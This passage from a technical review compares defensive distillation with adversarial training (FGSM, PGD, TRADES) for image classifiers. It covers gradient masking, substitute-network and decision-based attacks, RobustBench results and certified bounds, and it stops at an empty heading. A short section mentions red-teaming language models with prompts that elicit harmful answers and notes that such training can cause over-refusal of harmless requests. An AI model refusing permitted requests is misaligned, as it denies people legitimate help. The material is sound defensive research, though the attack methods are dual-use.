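The one-step attack raised the trained network's error rate by less than five percentage points. Using half of the same epsilon for a random step first, to leave the sharply curved region, raised it to 64.8%. This did more damage than two gradient steps, so the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. Transferred examples also did more damage than the direct one-step attack, which Carlini and Wagner had told evaluators to treat as a warning sign.

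This is gradient masking, but by a different mechanism from defensive distillation. The gradients pointed the wrong way rather than vanishing, and on average they were larger than in the ordinary network (0.17 compared with 0.10).

Tramèr and colleagues proposed taking some of the training attacks from other trained networks, because the network in training cannot weaken attacks it has no influence over. In each batch, this ensemble adversarial training switches between attacks on the current network and attacks on one of the fixed ones. For Inception ResNet v2, a larger ImageNet network, the highest error rate under any of 20 transferred attacks was 44.4% without a defence, 34.5% with one-step training and 27.0% with the ensemble version. Errors on unaltered images rose only from 19.6% to 20.2%. The ensemble network also came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition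 in which attackers could not see the networks.

Against white-box iterative and random-step attacks, however, ensemble training did about as badly as ordinary one-step training. Adding the random step to the training attack was not enough either. An MNIST network trained that way correctly classified more than 90% of the examples from the random-step attack, but only 18.0% of those from a 20-step attack.

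### Projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues instead made the training attack stronger. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small FGSM steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The attack starts at a random point within $\epsilon$ of the input and moves every pixel by $\alpha$ at each step. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel that has moved further than $\epsilon$ from its original value. For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps of 0.01 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.3. For CIFAR-10, they used seven steps of 2/255 and an $\epsilon$ of 8/255, which is eight brightness levels.

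The loss within $\epsilon$ of an image has many local maxima, so PGD could easily have stopped at poor ones. To test this, Madry et al. ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjecture that no other gradient-based attack will find perturbations with a much higher loss, in which case a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. The experiment supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it, since a rare and much more damaging perturbation could still exist.

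The size of the network mattered too. A robust network has to separate whole boxes of radius $\epsilon$ around the training inputs, which takes a more complicated boundary than separating the inputs alone. Small MNIST networks that learned successfully with ordinary training predicted the same class for every image when trained with PGD. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made a standard network ten times wider.

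Their networks' accuracy under white-box and transferred attacks was as follows:

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with Carlini and Wagner's logit loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| PGD examples from a second network trained the same way | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The adversarially trained networks show no signs of gradient masking. Iterative attacks lower accuracy more than FGSM does, direct attacks lower it more than transferred ones, and bypassing the softmax gives the attacker no advantage. PGD examples made on a normally trained copy of the CIFAR-10 network hardly worked, leaving accuracy at 86.0%.

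The MNIST result is less impressive than it looks because rounding each pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training, as Tramèr and colleagues point out. Rounding works because a shift of 0.3 does not carry a nearly black or nearly white pixel past the midpoint. Nothing so simple works for colour photographs, so the 45.8% on CIFAR-10 is better evidence for the method, though Mądry and colleagues called that result "still far from satisfactory".

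### TRADES

PGD training uses only attacked inputs, so it offers no direct way to choose between clean and robust accuracy. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two groups: inputs the network already gets wrong, and inputs it gets right that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

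$$\min_f \mathbb{E}\left\{L(f(x), y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x), f(x'))\right\}$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss. The right-hand term measures how far an attacker can move the network's output, whether or not the original prediction was right. It uses the network's own probabilities for the unaltered input, rather than the correct label, as a soft label for the attacked input, so unlabelled images can contribute to this part of the training. Implementations usually measure the difference between the two outputs with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes.

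The attack inside TRADES must start at a small random displacement from the original input. At the original input, the two outputs it compares are identical, so their difference is at its minimum and the gradient is zero.

The weight $1/\lambda$ controls the trade-off. Zhang and colleagues measured it with a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.031 (just under 8/255):

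| Weight on the robustness term | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight increases, each additional point of robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about four, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds six points and lowers clean accuracy by five. A larger network trained with a weight of 6 reached 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 47.04% robust accuracy for the network from Mądry and colleagues.

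Both results have largely held up against stronger attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defences with AutoAttack, the ensemble of attacks that Croce and Hein proposed in 2020, and records lower figures when someone finds a better attack. It lists accuracy under attack as 44.04% for the network from Mądry and colleagues and 53.08% for TRADES. An undefended network scores 0%, and a 2020 defence that regularises the network's Jacobian instead of training on adversarial examples scores 0.26%.

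### What it costs

Each attack step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network, about as much computation as an ordinary training step. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, the usual ten steps multiply the computation for each training iteration by nine. Zhang and colleagues put the slowdown at more than tenfold. Some versions need less computation, such as the method in *Fast is better than free* (2020), which returns to single steps from a random starting point. It scores 43.21% on RobustBench with a smaller network than the one from Mądry and colleagues. In every case, the finished network runs at normal speed.

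Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. The wide CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues scored 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with PGD training. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. Where an ordinary result existed for exactly the same architecture, the robust models' clean accuracy was on average 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 lower on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, both at an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet at an L-infinity epsilon of 4/255, and 4.0 on CIFAR-10 at an L2 epsilon of 0.5.

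The best recent models have narrowed the gap in clean accuracy, partly by training on far more images. The current leader on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 93.68%, only about a point below the undefended network listed there. But unlike that network, it trained on hundreds of millions of extra images, so the comparison understates the gap. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's data scores 99.5%. MixedNUTS combines a robust network with an ordinary one and reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy.

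Adversarial training also overfits in a way that ordinary training usually doesn't. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this with a ResNet-18 trained using ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy on test images jumps when the learning rate first drops, at epoch 100, and then declines as training continues, a pattern known as robust overfitting. A developer who trains until the loss stops falling gets a less robust network than one who stops earlier. Goodfellow and colleagues saw something similar in 2014, when the error on unaltered validation images levelled off while the error on attacked ones was still changing, and they used the error on attacked images to decide when to stop.

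### Perturbations it did not train on

The objective covers only the perturbations in $\mathcal{S}$. On MNIST, the robust accuracy of the network from Mądry and colleagues dropped sharply soon after epsilon passed the 0.3 used in training. Robustness can also drop when the attack uses a different norm. In the linear example, training against L-infinity attacks increased the L-infinity distance to the boundary from 1.43 to 2.00 but reduced the L2 distance from 2.18 to 2.00. Rounding MNIST pixels is a clearer example, since it removes every L-infinity change below about 0.5 but does nothing against an L0 attack that turns a few black pixels white.

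The loss is considerable in real networks. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, which had evaluated them all at an L-infinity epsilon of 8/255, under several norms and found an average worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points. A defender can train on several kinds of perturbation at once, but each one adds computation, and the defender has to anticipate it. Papernot and McDaniel raised this objection to adversarial training in 2017, and training with stronger attacks has only partly resolved it. PGD removed the dependence on one particular algorithm for finding perturbations, but not the dependence on a chosen norm and epsilon.

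### The leaderboards in 2026

The table's leading figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 at 8/255 are from RobustBench and date from April 2026. Bunzel reports the leading results for the other two settings.

| Dataset and epsilon | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
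| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The L2 and ImageNet figures are probably somewhat too high. Both come from MeanSparse, an operation that developers add to a network after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have led the table. An attack that uses a smoother approximation of the added operation to compute gradients lowered that score to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of attack lowered the score from 44.78% to 42.25%. So part of MeanSparse's apparent benefit was gradient masking, on top of the robustness the network already had.

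The ten highest entries for CIFAR-10 all use adversarial training or build on a network that was trained that way. According to Bunzel, the most recent model on the leaderboards dates from 2024, so newer work has to be judged from individual papers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a randomised network without any adversarial training, higher than the leaderboard's best. However, the two numbers come from different procedures, because the paper used a version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, which averages gradients over 20 random runs because any single gradient is noisy. After MeanSparse, it would also be sensible to wait for an attack designed for this network before concluding that adversarial training has been overtaken.

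### What data and compute have bought

Most of the rise from 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10 came with larger networks and more data. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) has two RobustBench entries with the same architecture, which score 65.87% with extra data and 57.14% without it. Since then, developers have mostly used synthetic images from generative models. The best result reached about 71% in 2023 with 50 million of these images, and Bartoldson and colleagues used 300 million for the current record.

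Changing the training method has improved robustness much less when the network and data stay the same. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares recent methods on PreActResNet-18, a small network. AWP, from 2020, has 81.11% clean accuracy and 50.09% robust accuracy, while RPAT, from 2025, has 82.27% and 50.75%. On RobustBench, the same architecture trained with 100 million synthetic images reaches 58.50% robust accuracy.

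Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how far scaling can go by training networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on datasets of different sizes and qualities, and fitting curves to the results. The curves suggested that the previous record holder was too large for the amount of computation used to train it, and a network with less than a third as many parameters beat it by about one percentage point with the same computation. But the curves level off near 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times as many as the record model used.

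The limit may lie partly in the test. The min-max objective assumes that no perturbation within $\epsilon$ changes the correct label, and at 8/255 this is sometimes false. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked images that the record model got wrong. Assuming that they would have recognised all the images the model got right, their average accuracy across all the test images was 90.46%. Using their answers and GPT-4's, the team judged 727 of the images invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable. Some of these clearly showed a different class, so the answer most people would give counts as an error. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human average to 96.46%.

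Three researchers from one team are a small sample, and the invalid images came from attacks on a single, unusually robust network. Still, the agreement between the human average and the fitted limit is a reason to doubt that 100% is the right target at this epsilon. Invalid images don't account for most of the shortfall, though, since the model still trails people by 17 points on the valid ones.

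### Language models

Developers can apply the same idea to language models by searching for prompts that produce a harmful answer and training the model to refuse them. The method is harder to define for text. Words are discrete, so an attacker can't move a prompt slightly along a gradient, and no agreed epsilon separates a small change from one that alters the meaning. Some researchers instead perturb the vectors that represent words inside the network, although a perturbed vector may not correspond to any real text. Just as adversarial training can lower an image classifier's clean accuracy, it can make a language model refuse harmless requests. Large language models are also expensive to train even without attack steps. Bartoldson and colleagues cite several papers that question whether making such models robust is practical, and consider the slow progress on CIFAR-10 a reason to take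 that doubt seriously.

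## The two defences under the same tests

In February 2017, OpenAI in a post and Goodfellow and Papernot in a companion post gave the two defences nearly the same assessment. Both defences worked much better than general remedies such as weight decay and dropout, but an attacker with more computing power could still break them. Both defences also masked gradients by accident. The evidence was that adversarial examples made on another network often fooled a defended network even when a direct attack on it failed. In both posts, they suggested that the two kinds of training do more to flatten a network's output than to make it classify more inputs correctly.

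This assessment was already generous to distillation, because Goodfellow and Papernot credit it with resisting FGSM and JSMA and do not cite Carlini and Wagner, who had broken it six months earlier. By adversarial training they usually meant training on single-step attacks, since Mądry and colleagues did not publish PGD training until later that year. Goodfellow and Papernot compare such defences to a game of whack-a-mole, in which closing one vulnerability leaves others open.

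### The substitute-network experiment

The evidence for masking came from Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, who ran the same black-box attack against both defences on MNIST. The attacker trains a substitute network on labels from the victim, beginning with about 100 images. For each image $x$, the attacker then adds a new one,

$$x + \lambda\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x F_c(x)\right)$$

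where $F_c$ is the substitute's output for the class $c$ that the victim assigned, and $\lambda$ is usually 0.1. These new images lie in the directions in which the substitute's output changes fastest, so the victim's labels for them are especially useful for locating its decision boundaries. The attacker has them labelled, retrains the substitute and repeats. Each round doubles the training set, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

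An inaccurate substitute can still produce adversarial examples that fool the target. One whose training started from digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad classified only 67% of MNIST test images correctly, but 78.72% of the FGSM examples made on it, with an epsilon of 0.3, fooled a network hosted by the company MetaMind.

Papernot and colleagues tested networks distilled at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. FGSM failed when they applied it directly to these networks, but succeeded at every temperature when they used the substitute to craft the examples. They plot the success rates without giving numbers. Gradient masking doesn't stop this attack because the attacker needs only labels from the distilled network and computes gradients on the substitute, where they are not masked.

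For adversarial training, they trained two networks on FGSM examples, one with an epsilon of 0.15 and the other with 0.3. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that fooled each network:

| Epsilon in training | Epsilon in the attack | Examples made on the defended network | Examples made on the substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
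| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

With a training epsilon of 0.15, the substitute's examples fooled the network far more often than the direct attack did, which indicates gradient masking. With 0.3, they fooled it about as often or less. Papernot and colleagues conclude that training for robustness to small perturbations only masks the network's gradients, while training for robustness to larger ones stops the black-box attack. They expected distillation to fail because it protects only against infinitesimal changes. The two 2017 posts mention the masking but leave out the good result at 0.3, which had already shown a difference between the two defences.

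The 71.25% is weaker evidence against adversarial training than it seems, because the attack used an epsilon of 0.4 on a network trained with 0.15. None of the attacks in the table stayed within 0.15. In another part of the study, FGSM with an epsilon of 0.4 fooled an undefended network between 43% and 76% of the time, depending on the substitute's architecture. The network trained at 0.15 therefore had little protection against perturbations almost three times as large, but the table doesn't show how it would do against perturbations of the size it trained on.

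The good result at 0.3 also needs caution, because all of the attacks took a single step, and networks trained on single-step attacks often fail against iterative ones. The experiment supports a difference between the two defences under transferred attacks, but it can't show that the network trained at 0.3 was robust.

Papernot and colleagues had first tried adversarial training on Google's hosted service, which did not let them make new adversarial examples at every training step, so they added many examples at infrequent intervals instead. The resulting network misclassified 8.75% of unaltered digits, and after six rounds of substitute training the attack fooled it every time. Adversarial training apparently needs fresh examples made against the current network, so studies that skip this step are a poor test of the method.

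### Results with FGSM and JSMA

*Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse and colleagues, 2016) found distillation to be the better defence for networks trained to recognise malicious Android apps. The dataset had 129,013 apps, 5,560 of them malicious, and recorded whether each app had each of 545,333 features, such as requesting a particular permission.

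They adapted JSMA so that the malware would still work after the attack. The attack could add at most 20 features and remove none, and each added feature had to take only one extra line in the app's manifest, the file that declares its components and permissions. Against undefended networks with two hidden layers of 200 units, the attack disguised between 63% and 69% of the malware that the networks had caught before.

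Distillation lowered this to around 40%, and to 38.5% in the best case. Retraining on adversarial examples did much less. With 100 extra examples, the attack's success rate on one network fell from 73% to 67%, and with 250 it rose to as much as 79%. (The main results table gives 63% rather than 73% for an undefended network of the same type. If that is the right baseline, retraining never helped this network.)

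Neither result is good evidence about the defence. The attack follows the derivative of the probability that an app is benign, and stops if no permitted feature has a positive derivative. A saturated softmax produces that situation, so the test would count masked gradients as successful protection. The retraining consisted of one additional epoch on a single batch containing 20 to 250 adversarial examples, all generated before the retraining began. Grosse and colleagues say that the process should ideally continue with new examples for each new network.

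In this experiment, distillation also greatly increased the share of malware that the networks missed when nobody was attacking, whereas it had no comparable drawback on images. Overall accuracy stayed between 93% and 95%, but that is uninformative because a classifier that labelled every app benign would score 95.7%.

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, made a fairer comparison by training the same convolutional network with each defence on MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN) and images of letters (notMNIST). For defensive distillation they used a temperature of 50, and for adversarial training they used fresh FGSM examples with an epsilon of 0.3. They then tested each network on adversarial examples made against it and against each of the others.

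The distilled networks generally did no better than undefended ones, and often did worse. On MNIST and notMNIST, a distilled network's gradient usually rounded to zero, so FGSM examples made on it were identical to the original images and fooled neither it nor any other network. This apparent robustness disappeared when the perturbation came from any other source.

Targeted FGSM also removed distillation's apparent robustness. Ross and Doshi-Velez found that under this attack the gradients no longer vanished and the distilled networks were about as vulnerable as the others, two years before Katzir and Elovici explained why. In a distilled network, the gradients for the correct class mostly vanished, while those for a wrong class were many orders of magnitude larger than in any other network. Adversarial training, unlike distillation, left gradients about the same size as in an undefended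 network, although gradients of normal size can still point the wrong way, as Tramèr and colleagues found with single-step adversarial training.

Their paper is mainly about a third defence, gradient regularisation, which penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the input during training. This trains the network directly for the smoothness that distillation was supposed to produce. The resulting networks resisted transferred FGSM examples about as well as adversarially trained ones, and better at an epsilon above the 0.3 used in adversarial training. Combining gradient regularisation with adversarial training gave the best results on SVHN. The accuracy tests used only single-step attacks, so they don't show how either method would do against a stronger one.

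In a pilot study, 11 people looked at adversarial examples made with JSMA on MNIST and with an iterative targeted attack on SVHN. To them, 40.0% of the SVHN examples made against undefended networks looked most like the attacker's chosen class, compared with 1.7% of those made against distilled networks. The attack had therefore changed the distilled network's classification while leaving the correct digit recognisable, which is what an attacker wants. The study was small and did not include adversarially trained networks, but it gives no sign that distillation made the network's classifications closer to a person's.

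### Attacks on text

Masking matters less when an attack uses the gradient only to decide what to change first. Soll, Hinz and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, using networks that sorted news articles into four categories and film reviews into good and bad. The attack ranks a text's words by the gradient and works down the list. It deletes adverbs, and for any other word it either replaces the word or adds another, drawing on synonyms, common typing errors and words that occur in only one class. In one case, inserting "Yukos" into a report on Olympic basketball changed the network's classification from sports to world news.

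Soll and colleagues distilled at temperatures from 10 to 40, with hard labels making up 10% of the loss:

| | News, undefended | News, distilled | Reviews, undefended | Reviews, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered texts | 75.9% | 72.8–74.4% | 88.5% | 78.0–82.5% |
| Attack success | 98.2% | 97.2–98.1% | 98.4% | 96.1–97.4% |
| Average number of changes | 3.5 | 3.9–4.5 | 14.8 | 17.3–19.3 |
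| Success of transferred examples | 36.9% | 32.3–33.7% | 25.0% | 19.9–25.3% |

Distillation slightly increased the number of changes the attack needed, but hardly affected its success. Soll and colleagues suggest this is because the attack never adds the gradient to the input. If distillation shrinks all of a text's gradients by the same factor, their order stays the same and the attack changes the same words. This reasoning would fail only if the gradients became exactly zero, which is less likely at these temperatures than at 100.

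More surprisingly, distillation reduced accuracy by 6 to 10.5 percentage points on the reviews, compared with less than 1.4 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The review networks were trained on only 4,000 texts and tested on 400, so the exact size of the loss is uncertain, but the claim that distillation barely reduces accuracy may hold only for the image networks used in the original experiments. Soll and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained network.

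### An attack that uses no gradient

The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), avoids gradients altogether. Like the attack through a substitute, it sees only the class that the network ranks first, but it needs no second network. It starts from an image that the network already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original:

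1. Take a random step that keeps the distance to the original image the same.
2. If the network still gives a wrong answer, take a small step towards the original.
3. Keep the new image if the answer is still wrong, and otherwise return to the previous one.
4. Repeat until the steps towards the original have become negligible.

The attack adjusts its random steps so that about half of them stay on the wrong side of the decision boundary. It ends near the boundary, often with an image nearly as close to the original as those found by gradient attacks. But it requires more computation. On an ImageNet network, it needed about 1.2 million predictions per image, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradients.

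Brendel and colleagues tested the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks from Carlini and Wagner's study, with and without distillation. With distillation, the median L2 distance to an adversarial example rose from 1.68 to 1.81 on MNIST and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10. These figures are converted from the squared L2 distance per feature that Brendel and colleagues report. FGSM failed on both distilled networks.

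Brendel and colleagues call the distances for distilled and ordinary networks fairly similar and conclude that distillation does not make a network significantly more robust. That conclusion fits MNIST, where the distance is 8% larger with distillation, better than CIFAR-10, where it is 52% larger. Carlini and Wagner had also found a much larger increase on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but left open whether their attack had worked less well on the distilled network. Masked gradients can't weaken the Boundary Attack, which doesn't use gradients, so distillation probably did move this CIFAR-10 network's decision boundaries slightly further from the images. The protection is still negligible, because an L2 change of 0.20 spread evenly over 3,072 features changes each feature by less than one of its 256 brightness levels.

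The paper does not test the attack on an adversarially trained network. Because the attack needs only the network's predicted labels, it would have been a good way to check whether PGD training had left adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.

### Distances that no attack can undercut

All the results so far give upper bounds on robustness. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), Weng and colleagues instead computed certified lower bounds. Each bound is a distance within which no adversarial example exists for a given target class.

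Their method, Fast-Lin, applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, Fast-Lin computes the range of values that each unit in the first layer can receive. If the range is entirely positive, the unit passes its input on, and if it is entirely negative, the unit outputs zero. If the range includes both signs, Fast-Lin encloses the unit's output between two straight lines. It repeats the calculation for each later layer, up to the logits. If the correct class's logit must stay above the target's, the network is safe from that targeted attack at this $\epsilon$. A binary search finds the largest $\epsilon$ for which the proof works.

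The proof depends only on which logit is larger, so a saturated softmax does not affect the result. The method is therefore well suited to comparing the two defences.

Weng and colleagues computed the bounds for fully connected MNIST networks without a defence, with distillation at a temperature of 100, and with PGD training at an epsilon of 0.3. The table gives the average certified L-infinity distance:

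| Network and target class | Undefended | Distilled | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, second most likely class | 0.018 | 0.027 | 0.147 |
| Three layers, random class | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.173 |
| Three layers, least likely class | 0.024 | 0.050 | 0.201 |
| Four layers, second most likely class | 0.007 | 0.016 | 0.096 |
| Four layers, random class | 0.008 | 0.020 | 0.112 |
| Four layers, least likely class | 0.009 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

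Distillation raised the certified distance by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, and adversarial training by a factor of 8 to 14. The gain from distillation is larger than one might expect from the attack results, but a higher lower bound doesn't necessarily mean a more robust network, because the bounds are loose. On the undefended three-layer network, the certified distance for a random target was 0.022, while Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average of 0.148. Distillation may have moved the decision boundary a little, or it may have produced weights for which the straight-line approximation is tighter.

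With adversarial training, the certified distance for a random target on the three-layer network is 0.173. This is greater than the 0.148 at which the attack succeeded on the undefended network, so the true average distance must have grown, even if the bounds are loose. With distillation, the certified distance is 0.038, which is compatible with no improvement. On the four-layer networks, the bounds are too loose to prove an improvement even for adversarial training.

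The networks are small, and the averages come from 100 test images. The certified distances are well below the epsilon of 0.3 used in training, so they prove less robustness than attacks on PGD-trained networks suggest. But they are the only evidence in this comparison that an adaptive attack could not overturn.

### How the 2017 verdict came apart

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested whether newer defences had the same flaw as distillation. They examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. Their new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially.

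They describe three ways in which a defence can obfuscate gradients, each with its own remedy:

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong because an operation has no useful derivative or because of numerical instability. The attacker runs the network normally, but replaces that operation with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.
- **Stochastic gradients** change from run to run because the defence is random. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs.
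- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as repeatedly cleaning an image before classifying it. The attacker searches over a different set of variables for which the gradient stays usable.

Defensive distillation was not among the nine defences. Its failure is closest to the numerical kind of shattered gradient, since 32-bit rounding turns the gradient into zero. An attacker can avoid this problem by attacking the logits, as Carlini and Wagner did in 2016.

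The two papers that did not rely on obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. One, by Mądry and colleagues, trained with PGD, and its CIFAR-10 network classified 47% of images correctly under attack at an L-infinity epsilon of 0.031, about as many as the paper had reported. The other used cascade adversarial training, which trains a network on iterative adversarial examples made from an earlier network and single-step examples made from the current one. Its accuracy under attack was only 15% at an epsilon of 0.015, where the PGD-trained network's was more than 70%. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce this result either, because the method's developers had already tested it against a strong attack and made only a modest claim.

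Thermometer encoding, one of the failed defences, shows that adversarial training can fail when the attack used in training is weak. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. This has no useful gradient, so its developers designed a special attack and used it in adversarial training. They reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an epsilon of 0.031. Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network had already lowered this to 67%, which should have been a warning that the special attack was weak. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the network through a smooth approximation of the encoding, accuracy dropped to 30%, well below that of PGD training without the encoding.

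Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a defence is hiding gradients:

- single-step attacks work better than iterative ones
- black-box attacks work better than white-box ones
- attacks with no limit on the perturbation do not always succeed
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
- a larger epsilon does not increase the success rate

Distilled networks show several of these signs under FGSM. Attacks through a substitute network succeed where direct attacks fail. Even an unlimited attack fails, because when the gradient is zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged at any epsilon. Mądry and colleagues had already tested their own network for all these signs.

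In February 2017, the two defences looked alike because researchers had mostly tested them with one-step attacks and adversarial training also used such attacks. Training on one-step attacks often masks gradients, so that comparison was accurate for many networks of the time. But developers could repair adversarial training by replacing FGSM with PGD, which is harder to defeat by masking gradients. Distillation can't be repaired this way because it trains only on unaltered images.

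### Comparison

The table compares high-temperature distillation with PGD training. The costs for distillation and single-step adversarial training come from Ross and Doshi-Velez.

| | Defensive distillation | Adversarial training with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Main change to the network | Much larger logits, which saturate the softmax at a temperature of 1; decision boundaries stay nearly where they were | Decision boundaries further from the training inputs, for the norm used in training |
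| Attack needed in training | No | Yes, with a chosen norm and epsilon |
| Training computation | About twice the usual amount | About nine times or more with ten attack steps; about three times for the single-step version |
| Computation in use | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Accuracy on unaltered inputs | Less than 1.4 points lower on MNIST and CIFAR-10; 6 to 10.5 points lower on film reviews | About 8 points lower on average on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 |
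| Result under adaptive attack | Every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image tested falls to small perturbations | About 44% robust accuracy for the 2017 CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, and 74% for the best recent one |
| Examples from an undefended network | Succeed | Mostly fail |
| Certified L-infinity distance on MNIST | 1.5 to 2.6 times the undefended network's | 8 to 14 times the undefended network's |
| Evidence of robustness | Failure of attacks that did not allow for the defence | Adaptive attacks by independent researchers, a public leaderboard and certified bounds on small networks |

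Distillation takes less computation than adversarial training and usually reduces accuracy less, but these advantages matter little if an attacker can still change almost any prediction. The more important claim in its favour concerns the second row of the table.

### Is it an advantage not to choose an attack?

Papernot and McDaniel hoped that distillation would depend less on the particular attack than adversarial training does. The protection from PGD training depends on the norm and epsilon used in training, but distillation's protection depended even more on the attack. Distillation worked against FGSM and the version of JSMA that uses probabilities. It failed against attacks on the logits, examples from a substitute model, the word-ranking attack, the Boundary Attack and, in Ross and Doshi-Velez's tests, targeted FGSM. Although the defender chose no particular attack to defend against,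 distillation protected only against attacks that needed the gradient of a saturated softmax.

Distillation has one small point in its favour. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner needed somewhat larger perturbations in all three norms to fool the distilled network than the undistilled one, even though its training did not target any of those norms. If the increases had been several times larger, this would have been a real advantage over adversarial training.

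Like distillation, gradient regularisation makes networks smoother without using an attack, and its early results against FGSM were better than distillation's. However, the closely related 2020 defence that penalises a network's Jacobian has almost no robust accuracy on RobustBench. This is a reason to doubt that encouraging smoothness at the training images is enough, though one failure doesn't rule out the whole approach.

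Choosing a norm and an epsilon also has the benefit of producing a claim that others can test. Athalye and colleagues recommend that every defence come with such a claim, for example 90% accuracy at an L-infinity epsilon of 0.031 against an attacker with full access. A PGD-trained network comes with one almost automatically. The case for distillation rested on the success rates of particular attacks, which nobody could refute by finding a better attack.

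### Current advice

The advice from Athalye and colleagues remains a good standard for judging either defence. They say a developer should state what the attacker knows and may change, and then design an attack for the finished defence. If the developer later changes the defence, the attack must account for the change. They also warn against treating a slow attack as protection. A network that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second if the perturbations are equally large. The extra time that Carlini and Wagner's attacks take is therefore not evidence that distillation makes a network more robust.

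Recent surveys still include defensive distillation among the available defences. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list it beside adversarial training as a current strategy for making reinforcement learning agents robust. These agents learn by trial and error, and an attacker can manipulate what they observe. Sen (2026), in *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence*, calls adversarial training one of the most widely studied approaches and names distillation among the alternatives. Sen writes that these defences, taken together, have had "partial success" against certain attacks, but that some are resource-intensive and others fail against adaptive attacks.

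High-temperature distillation alone is not an adequate defence for a classifier that has to withstand deliberate attacks, while PGD training gives substantial but incomplete protection against the perturbations it was designed for. The experiments therefore don't support choosing distillation over adversarial training to save compute. A reader could easily make that choice from a list like Sen's, which has defensive distillation and gradient masking as separate techniques, although masking was the main reason distillation appeared to work.

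## Combining distillation with adversarial training

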